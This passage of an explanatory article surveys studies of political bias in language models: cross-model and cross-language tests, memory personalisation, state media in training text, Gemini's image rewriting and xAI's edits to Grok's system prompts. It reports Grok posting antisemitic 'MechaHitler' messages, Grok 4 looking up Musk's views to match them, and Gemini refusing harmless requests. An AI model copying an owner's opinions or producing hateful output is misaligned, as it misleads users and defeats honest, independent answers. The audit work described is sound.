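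Buyl and colleagues tried to follow this advice when they compared 19 models in a study released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, using only the words "Tell me about" and the person's name, with no hint of a political test. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description, told it that "someone" had written it, and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude, for example, rated its own description of the whistleblower Edward Snowden as neutral.

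The researchers did this in late 2024 in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, using each model only in the languages it supported. The 77 combinations of model and language produced 307,307 rated descriptions. The researchers discarded about a sixth of these, mostly because the model had refused to describe the person or its description did not match Wikipedia.

To find patterns, they had GPT-4 read each person's Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, such as support for the European Union. The average rating for each tag gave every combination of model and language a profile of 61 numbers, ***x***. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then looks for the direction ***w*** along which these profiles differ most. The share of the variation that lies along this direction is

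Var(***w*** · ***x***)/Σ Var(*x*ⱼ)

where *x*ⱼ is the average for tag *j*. Here the share was 54.7%. At one end of this axis were profiles that favoured progressive and pluralist figures, and at the other were profiles that favoured conservative nationalists. A second axis, roughly from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several great powers, accounted for another 11.3%.

The axis describes how the models differ from one another. It has no neutral point, so it cannot show whether any model is to the left or right of the public.

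### Differences by language, region and company

The language of the request affected a model's position. In English, French and Spanish, models were relatively favourable towards people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. In Chinese they were more favourable towards supporters of China, and in Russian towards critics of the West.

Ratings also differed by the region where a company was based. Western models rated people associated with equality and minority groups relatively high, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively low. However, only two models, Jais and Silma, came from Arab countries, so one unusual model could have changed that result considerably.

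In one comparison, Buyl and colleagues looked at American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the two groups differed in both language and company, the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from each.

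Models from companies in the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable towards people associated with progressive values. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, differed most from Gemini and was more favourable towards people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable towards people concerned with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan towards those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the domestic market, while Alibaba also wants to do well on international leaderboards. If so, the companies' aims would explain the difference, but the researchers had no evidence from inside either company.

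The study's title attributes such differences to the creators' ideology, but the researchers measured only the models' output. They used each company's name and location as a proxy for its staff's beliefs.

### Models that grade their own text

Letting each model rate its own descriptions makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose two models write the same account of Snowden, including a line about the global debate on privacy that followed his leaks. If one model rates the text positive because of that line and the other rates it neutral, the study records a difference even though users of both models would read the same words. Self-rating can also hide a slant that most readers would notice, because a model might praise a leader and still rate the description neutral.

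In a simple version, the rating that model *g* gives to a text by model *w* is *a*(*w*) + *b*(*g*), where *a* is how favourable the text is and *b* is how generously the model grades. When models 1 and 2 each grade themselves, the difference between their scores is

[*a*(1) − *a*(2)] + [*b*(1) − *b*(2)]

If one model graded every text, the second bracket would be zero, leaving only the difference between the texts. Buyl and colleagues rejected this option because the grader's own ideology would have influenced all the results. Their concern is reasonable, since a grader may treat some political figures more generously than others, and those differences do not cancel out. They also considered having every model grade every text but decided that it would cost too much and complicate the analysis.

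The researchers could have had the models grade each other's descriptions of a sample of people. All 19 models support English, so having each model grade all 19 descriptions of each of 200 people would take 72,200 ratings, less than a quarter of the number in the study. The researchers could then have measured how much of the gap between Gemini and Grok came from their descriptions and how much from their grading.

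Discarding refusals may also have hidden some differences between models. When the researchers asked GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, to rate its text about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the reply changed the subject. They recorded the answer as "unknown" and left it out. If models don't rate the figures who are most sensitive in their own country, the remaining answers will make the models look more alike than they are.

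### An American test and a Swedish one

The models in that study are now two years old. Newer tests cover later versions, but they appear to contradict each other.

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test of six models on more than two dozen policy questions. Each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Four-fifths of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. DeepSeek's model was nearly as one-sided. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

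Some models' answers did not match their makers' declared aims. Grok, which Musk has promoted as an alternative to "woke" AI, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning answers 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The test had so few questions that this could mean 12 answers against one. Even so, the result is evidence that a model does not simply take on its makers' politics. One possible reason is that conservative designers, like everyone else, rely on existing text and often on models that other companies trained.

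OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude in this way and that it normally has more room for context. The *Post* asked every question five times to check for consistency, and the share of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

The Swedish test used longer texts. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write on 107 issues before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. Most of the issues came from online voting guides, which match users with parties. The researchers combined each issue with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media post, and presented each combination neutrally, positively and negatively, which made 24,717 requests per model and about 148,000 in total. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the answers into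 refusals and five grades of support or opposition.

For the neutral requests, the researchers scored each answer from +2 for text that only supported the proposal to −2 for text that only opposed it. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok produced 11 texts that only supported the idea, one that mostly did, 25 balanced ones, 17 that mostly opposed it and 20 that only opposed it. Leaving out three refusals, its average was

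(11 × 2 + 1 − 17 − 20 × 2)/74 ≈ −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok, an American model, was the outlier on Swedish politics. It was also more supportive than the others of stricter policies on migration and crime, such as deporting foreigners for minor offences. OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced text, which made up at least half of its answers on 77 of the 107 issues. Claude, Gemini, the Chinese model DeepSeek and the French model Mistral had similar profiles, although they come from three countries.

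The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. They took the parties' positions from the voting guides, scored them as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and averaged the distance over 97 issues. The table shows three models and four parties, and lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Party | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
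| Moderates (centre-right) | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Sweden Democrats (nationalist right) | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

The Social Democrats were slightly closer to all six models than the other parties were, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as showing that most models are near the centre of Swedish politics.

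The way the researchers measured distance contributes to that result. If a model's score on an issue, *b*, is no more extreme than the party's score, *p*, the distance between them is

|*b* − *p*| = |*p*| − *b* × sign(*p*)

The first term is how firmly the party holds its position, and only the second depends on whether the model agrees. If a model wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue, *b* would always be 0, and the nearest party would be whichever gave the mildest answers, even if that party was far to the left or right. OpenAI's model was balanced on most issues, so its distances mainly reflect how firm each party's answers were. Averaging the second term alone would better measure which party a model agrees with.

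### Why the tests disagree

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. Google's was the most progressive American model in 2024 and the most balanced in June 2026. The results may differ partly because the researchers tested different versions of the models. But the tests also used different tasks and different definitions of neutrality.

| Test | Task | Standard of comparison | Result |
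|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | Describe a person and rate the text | Other models | Gemini more progressive than other American models |
| Schaul | Answer a policy question in 30 words | Arguments from both left and right | Most models lean left |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write a text in Swedish | Balanced text and party positions | No clear party preference |

A 30-word limit leaves little space for a second argument, so a model that would normally discuss both sides may give only one. Both can fit, however, since Gemini usually included them. A short answer may show which argument a model puts first, and a longer answer may show whether it also discusses the other side.

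The wording of the Swedish requests probably also affected the results. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support. No model mainly opposed any proposal when given these neutral requests. The models other than Grok supported adding a third legal gender, but also leaned towards repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender (+0.79). A person with a settled view would be unlikely to support both. The models seem partly to have written in favour of whatever the request mentioned, which makes them look moderate when the proposals come from both left and right.

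Where an opinion falls on the political spectrum depends on the country. In the *Post*'s test, OpenAI's model endorsed a single public health insurer and argued against the death penalty, which are both left-wing positions in America. Sweden has a large welfare state and no death penalty, and opposing executions there would hardly distinguish one party's supporters from another's. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in IssueBench, an earlier American study by Röttger and others that used the same kind of writing task, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Models could therefore be on the left by American standards and near the centre by Swedish ones while giving much the same answers.

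Researchers in Denmark, using a questionnaire for parliamentary candidates, got a result between the two. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes the models as centrist or left of centre and reports that the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice.

The definition of neutrality matters most when one side of an argument is much weaker. Gemini's answers contained both sides even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. No other model's answer included a case for conquest. By the *Post*'s measure, Gemini's answer was the neutral one, but many readers would consider it a failure of judgement.

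The questions in the *Post*'s test came from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, in which a representative sample of 10,000 Americans judged whether models' answers were slanted. They preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position. Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could use such ratings to build models that more people trust. Using public ratings avoids relying on one reporter's idea of left and right, but a company that adjusted its model until nobody complained might also remove true statements that many people dislike.

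Newer designs have fixed some of the problems Röttger and colleagues identified. IssueBench drew 3,916 writing templates from real requests to chatbots, and Bruinsma and colleagues, who include Röttger, took their 77 tasks from that collection. With so many tasks, one oddly worded request cannot determine the result. These designs still require a judgment of each text's political direction. In the Swedish study, a Google model made those judgments, including for text written by another Google model, and the researchers had not yet finished checking its labels against human ones.

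### Memory and personalised answers

All these tests used new conversations with no information about the user. Ordinary ChatGPT users often have months of earlier conversations, which the product can use when it answers.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, measured how ChatGPT's memory affects its answers to election questions. The researchers recruited 160 Americans in five states with close Senate races. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, a browser extension sent the same kinds of election questions through each person's own ChatGPT account. It sent every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one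 from Anthropic, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without information on whether memory had been on.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers' figures imply a shift of roughly 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by one point. The shift came mainly from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made a recommendation.

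The effect is small, and the researchers describe their analysis as preliminary. An average can hide a larger shift among people who talk to ChatGPT about politics every day. Turning memory off may not remove all personalisation, because the model often still has access to a user's name and approximate location.

The direction of the shift matters more than its size for understanding designers' influence. The same feature moved answers to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans, so it cannot be passing on one political view held by OpenAI's staff. The shift results from a decision to make the product remember its users, but its direction depends on the user's politics. An audit that reports a single political position for ChatGPT will miss this difference between users.

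### State media in the training text

A model may also acquire a political slant from its training text without any designer wanting it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State media control influences large language models* that governments already influence models this way by controlling newspapers and broadcasters.

The researchers studied China in most detail. Its Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and the researchers had identified 530,694 articles based on them. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. Then they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, around 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders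 or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the data.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs of the same material in the models' output. They gave several models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

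Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on additional Chinese documents. One copy received scripted articles, another received unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar topics and dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then had the same kind of English-language fine-tuning. When asked in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on the most scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

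If commercial models have learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, they chose it about half the time, as one would expect by chance. The pattern was similar for other models and for questions from real users, with AI models as the judges.

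The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers compared answers about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in the local language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English. The researchers later repeated the main tests of commercial models on newer versions and got similar results.

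Some of this evidence is open to other interpretations. Llama 2 was trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have affected it much more than they would affect a model trained on millions of Chinese pages. People writing in Chinese may also be more positive about China for reasons unrelated to state media, although the third copy of Llama partly controls for this. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state influence on training text best explains all the results together.

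If they are right, ChatGPT can describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese without anyone at OpenAI sympathising with that government or the government making demands on the company. Training on web text is still OpenAI's design choice, but the political slant comes from people who had no part in building the model.

### Separating the text from the designers

This explanation could account for many of the language differences that Buyl and colleagues found, because the same company's model answered differently in different languages. It explains differences between companies less well. To compare the effects of language and company, a researcher needs models from both countries answering in both languages. The table gives invented scores for how favourably two models describe the Chinese government.

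| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 40 | 55 |
| Chinese model | 70 | 80 |

The Chinese model answering in Chinese and the American model answering in English differ by 40 points. Changing only the language shifts the American model by 15 points, while the two models differ by 30 points when both answer in English, so the company matters more than the language in this example.

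Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, made a comparison like this with real models, but measured censorship rather than praise. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the five American models refused fewer than 3%. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

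Training text alone is unlikely to explain this result. On 30 less sensitive subjects, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. If Chinese models refused more often because they are less capable or because their users want different things, they should have refused many of those questions too. Pan and Xu think regulation is the most likely reason. Since August 2023, China has required AI companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before offering many services to the public. The version of ChatGLM tested, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect. But ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which could explain its low refusal rate equally well, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved a causal link.

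The Chinese government may therefore influence models in two ways. Its newspapers supply text that makes even American models more favourable to it in Chinese, and its regulations make Chinese companies restrict what their models say in any language. Only the second is an effect of the organisation that makes the model, because the regulations place demands on the designers.

It can be hard to tell whether a particular answer results from the company's decisions or from the text the model was trained on. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The company might have trained the model to avoid the subject, or censors might have removed so much writing about him from the Chinese web that the training text contained little about him. Even comparing models in English does not fully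 rule out the influence of the training text, because Waight and colleagues found that additional training in Chinese also affected Llama's answers in English.

A developer that saves its model at every stage, as the makers of Olmo 3 do, could separate these causes. It could train two copies from the same starting point, one on the state articles and one on an equal amount of other Chinese text, and ask both the same questions before and after fine-tuning. A difference between the copies before fine-tuning would come from the articles. If both copies became more favourable to the government or began to refuse questions only after fine-tuning, the cause would be the examples, ratings or written principles the designers chose.

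If a model showed no language gap, the result would be harder to interpret. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap by secretly translating every question into one language before the model answers. The answers would then agree across languages but could still reflect the slant of the training text.

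## Gemini's image generator and Grok: records of changed instructions

Companies often change the instructions of a product that people already use. If the date of the change is known, outsiders can compare the product's output before and after it, even though most developers don't save a model at every stage for outsiders to rerun.

Comparing one product's answers before and after a change to its instructions usually gives stronger evidence of the instructions' effect than comparing two products, which differ in many ways at once. If xAI adds a sentence to Grok's system prompt on a Sunday, Monday's Grok probably has the same training text and ratings as Saturday's, so there are far fewer possible explanations for a change in its answers.

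A chatbot's answers may also change for reasons other than its new instructions. The company may update the model or its search tool at the same time. A chatbot that searches the web may answer differently because the news has changed, and people who hear about a scandal may try to provoke the same answers again. Researchers can rule out these explanations by giving the same model the old and new instructions on the same day and asking it the same questions many times under each. They need the old instructions to do this, which they had for some versions of Grok but not for Gemini.

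### Gemini's pictures of people

Early image generators often drew a white man when a user asked for a chief executive or someone in another well-paid profession. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* (2024) notes that Midjourney, another early generator, tended to draw a white, slightly sexualised figure when asked only for a woman. These programs learn from existing pictures and fill in whatever a request leaves open with what is common in those pictures.

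A developer can correct this by collecting more varied pictures, as Adobe did when it paid photographers for thousands of new photos. Rewriting users' requests is much cheaper. A program edits the request before the image model receives it, without changing the model itself. It might change "a chief executive at a desk" to "a South Asian woman who is a chief executive, at a desk". OpenAI did this when it added the image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT, inserting details of gender and race into users' requests.

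Google did something similar in Gemini, which began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were posting Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis and reporting that it seemed to refuse every request for a white man. Google paused the generation of all pictures of people on 22 February.

The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had wanted the feature to work for users around the world, who might expect a range of people when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. He blamed tuning that had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and a model that had become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. He did not explain why the model had become so cautious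 or publish the instructions involved.

The first fault is easy to miss in testing. Suppose one request in 500 is about a historical group whose members nearly all looked alike. A tester who tries 100 typical requests has an 82% chance of including none of that kind (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). A million requests from the public would include about 2,000 of them.

### A badly written rule or a political one

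On one reading, Google had a reasonable aim but specified it badly. Developers have to choose a standard for pictures of a present-day chief executive, as they do for the stories about nurses. The historical record sets the standard for pictures of German soldiers of the 1930s, so a rule that treats both requests alike will get one of them wrong. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI who was judging from outside Google, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google had probably not given its staff enough time or resources.

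Conservative critics thought the pictures revealed the politics of Google's staff. The errors give this view some support, since Gemini added diversity where it did not belong and reportedly refused requests for white men in particular. A team with more conservative members might have thought to test a request for a white family before the launch. In that case, the staff's backgrounds would have affected the product through their choice of tests, even if nobody wanted to distort history.

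But the same errors would appear if the staff had no strong political views and the company feared headlines about racist pictures. Platformer describes bad publicity as one reason for rewriting requests. OpenAI had used the method earlier, so the idea was not unique to Google's employees, although people at both companies might share a political outlook.

Google admits that it tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures and that this caused errors, so the public record supports the claim that designers' choices affected the output. The record does not establish whether the designers' politics mattered. Google has not named the people who wrote or approved the rule, or disclosed whether anybody objected. Google says it made an honest mistake, which is plausible, but it would have reason to say so even if it were untrue.

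Google began letting users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, starting with paying users and using a newer model, Imagen 3. Because the model had changed too, better pictures would not show whether Google had rewritten the rule, dropped it or built a model that handled it better. Google has since moved to later image models, so the failures of 2024 are poor evidence of what its products do now.

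A current test would need at least three kinds of image request, each repeated perhaps a hundred times: a chief executive, a German soldier in 1943 and a white veterinarian with a dog. If the soldiers were historically accurate but nearly all the executives were white men, Google would seem to have abandoned the mitigation. If the soldiers were accurate and the executives varied, Google would seem to have made the mitigation more precise. The veterinarian requests would show whether the needless refusals had stopped.

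### Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk has stated his aims for Grok much more openly than Google stated its aims for Gemini. He promised that Grok would be "maximally truth-seeking" and advertised it as the most "based" chatbot, which Platformer explains as the one least compromised by liberal dogma. These aims can conflict when the evidence on a question favours the liberal side, because a truthful answer will then disappoint an owner who wants the chatbot to sound less liberal.

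xAI's system prompts provide an unusually detailed record of attempts to change Grok's answers. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce several edits from the company's published history, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* (2025) describes others. The table combines them with press reports from the time.

| Date in 2025 | Change | What followed |
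|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Users found the line and xAI removed it |
| May | A warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated the claim in public and xAI disabled the instruction |
| 6 July | Make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Some answers moved to the right |
| 7 July | A code update brought back old instructions | Grok posted antisemitic messages |
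| 9 July | xAI deleted the 6 July line | |
| 11–12 July | Distrust mainstream media; permission to be politically incorrect returned | More answers moved to the right |
| 15 July | Do not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok | |

Neumann and colleagues date the renewed permission to 12 July, while The Decoder dates it to 15 July. The difference matters because anyone matching answers to instructions needs to know which instructions were in force when each answer was given.

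xAI blamed the February change on one employee. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the person had not asked for approval, had previously worked at OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk had not been involved.

This explanation is also a claim that a designer's background mattered. It is odd because Musk accuses OpenAI of left-wing bias, yet the instruction protected Musk and Trump from criticism. An employee might have written it to please Musk without being told to. Outsiders could read the instruction but could not check who wrote it or why.

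The changes in early July followed a public complaint in June, when a user objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that the new instructions also had Grok assume that media viewpoints were biased, and that Grok, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, had called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

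### The July incident

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on X, Musk's social network. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the surrounding code, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, had added obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt. The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

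xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them causes a fault. It named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another asked it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

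None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. But a chatbot told to match the tone of a thread may write something hateful if the earlier posts are hateful, so the wording of an instruction can have effects its author did not intend. This explanation is less convincing for the unprompted Nazi references that Engadget also reports.

Outsiders could not repeat xAI's experiment. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the company's published prompt history. xAI was copying prompts into that history by hand, and the old instructions had entered through the code.

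The Decoder connects the incident with the instruction of 6 July, while xAI blamed the old lines. Both may have contributed. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact, which Poynter owns, that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". xAI deleted the 6 July sentence the day after the incident, which would be a sensible precaution whether or not the sentence was to blame. Neumann and colleagues attribute the incident to "unauthorized changes", but xAI's July statement described a faulty update rather than a rogue employee.

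### Answers to 41 fixed questions

The *New York Times* measured the effect of these instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters put xAI's old system prompts into Grok through its API, which lets outside programs use the model. This let them compare the instructions without waiting for xAI to change them, avoiding most of the problems of an ordinary before-and-after comparison. The test covered thousands of answers, according to WUSF (2025).

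The clearest changes were on questions that Musk or his supporters had argued about. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose "without neutral statistics" under its May instructions, but under the 6 July instructions it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The 8 July version said there were potentially infinite genders, and the 11 July version said there were two.

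The results across all 41 questions were more mixed. FlowingData (2025) quotes the *Times* as finding that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. A split of 21 to 14 would be weak evidence of a general shift to the right, because 35 coin tosses produce at least 21 heads about 16% of the time. But more than 21 answers may have moved right, and the differences between subjects suggest that the changes were not random.

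The instructions may have accidentally pushed some answers left. A chatbot that distrusts official sources might argue for less government, which would count as right-wing on taxes but could count as left-wing on abortion. xAI did not make Grok uniformly conservative by editing a few sentences. Musk was still complaining in July that Grok was too "woke". In the *Washington Post*'s test in June 2026, Grok gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

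The *Times* also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant, if both versions used the same underlying model. The claim that the choices were deliberate is a reasonable inference from Musk's complaints and the wording of the prompts.

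When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix this by morning, and Grok soon named low fertility rates instead, a subject he often raises. This looks like direct control by the owner, but Grok can also read posts on X, so Musk's public complaint might have influenced the answer without any new instruction.

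These events come close to the dated record needed to show that an organisation affects what its system says. They also show that the categories of organisation and background can overlap. To an xAI engineer, Musk's complaint is pressure from an employer. But Musk also shapes the system himself, so his politics are part of a designer's background.

### A model that looked up its owner's opinions

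Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that it was xAI's Grok 4, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said to match their views (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On this account, Musk's public statements could affect Grok's answers without anyone instructing it to agree with him, because the model could identify its maker and search the web. xAI treated this as a fault and on 15 July added the line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder (2025) reproduced a comment in the prompt acknowledging that the underlying model also needed a fix.

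There is less public evidence about whether xAI tried to influence Grok's politics through its raters. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that in spring 2025 the company asked its human data team to sign a waiver agreeing to work with profane and sexual material. The reporters connect the waiver with a push to attract users. It shows that management changed what the team had to handle, but it is not evidence of political instructions.

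### Later versions of Grok

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour by releasing a new model, in which case outsiders have no edited instructions to read. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compares Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. A scripted user revealed a political identity, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Each version had 50 conversations with each of five kinds of user, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

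Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice. When it did, it agreed with users on both sides, and its answers averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3's answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with liberals, depending on how often they had pressed it, but still averaged 0.83 with strong conservatives.

Timoneda concludes that the newer version leans more conservative. The shift is clearest in its answers to liberals. Answers to moderate conservatives became less restrictive, with the average rising from 1.9 to 3.58, although Grok 4.3 answered these users more often.

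Counting refusals as neutral would hide most of this. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions with an average score of *m*, and every refusal counts as 5, its overall average is

5 + *a*(*m* − 5)

If a model answered 15% of the time and its average answer moved from 7 to 3, its overall average would fall only from 5.3 to 4.7. Grok's actual averages on this measure were 5.10 and 4.72.

The comparison used the same script and judge for both versions, but it cannot show why Grok changed. Timoneda notes that the shift matches Musk's public statements but could also be a side effect of other training decisions. Nobody can now repeat the test on Grok 3, because xAI no longer offers it.

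The sources Grok finds through web search may also have affected its recommendations in a test before the November 2026 midterm elections. The research studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University forced Grok to choose a candidate in nearly 500 races, and it recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Grok's search results often included conservative sources, such as a Christian voter guide that appeared in 39% of answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). However, a model without web access may also refuse because it has too little information about the candidates.

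The researchers also noticed that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions that users could not see, so even a complete copy of the published system prompt may not include everything that influences an answer.

### What outsiders could find out

The table compares four of the changes.

| Change | Who decided | Layer | When outsiders noticed | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
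| Gemini, February 2024 | Unnamed Google staff | Request rewriting and tuning | Within three weeks of launch | The pictures |
| Grok, February 2025 | One employee, according to xAI | System prompt | Before xAI removed the line; exact delay unclear | The instruction |
| Grok, 6 July 2025 | xAI, after Musk promised a fix | System prompt | Within two days | The instruction and its effect |
| Grok, 7 July 2025 | Nobody intentionally, according to xAI | Code that added old instructions | Within a day | The posts, but not the full prompt |

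The speed of the response depended largely on how visible the failure was. Anyone could see that something was wrong with a picture of a Black Nazi soldier or a post praising Hitler. A small change in how a chatbot describes tax policy is much harder to spot, so the known cases probably overrepresent crude changes and changes that went wrong.

These records also overrepresent companies that reveal their instructions. Researchers know more about xAI's political edits than about Google's partly because xAI published many of its prompts, so xAI's longer record does not show that it interferes more often. Other companies edit their prompts too. Neumann and colleagues found that within months, Anthropic changed its instructions for Claude from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions of it.

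When a company keeps its prompt secret, outsiders can still look for a change in the answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose. An auditor asks the same questions several times on two dates. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists. If **μ**₁ and **μ**₂ are the average embeddings on the two dates, their similarity is

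*s* = (**μ**₁ · **μ**₂)/(|**μ**₁| |**μ**₂|)

The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates, recalculating *s* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a similarity as low as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation and the auditor records a change.

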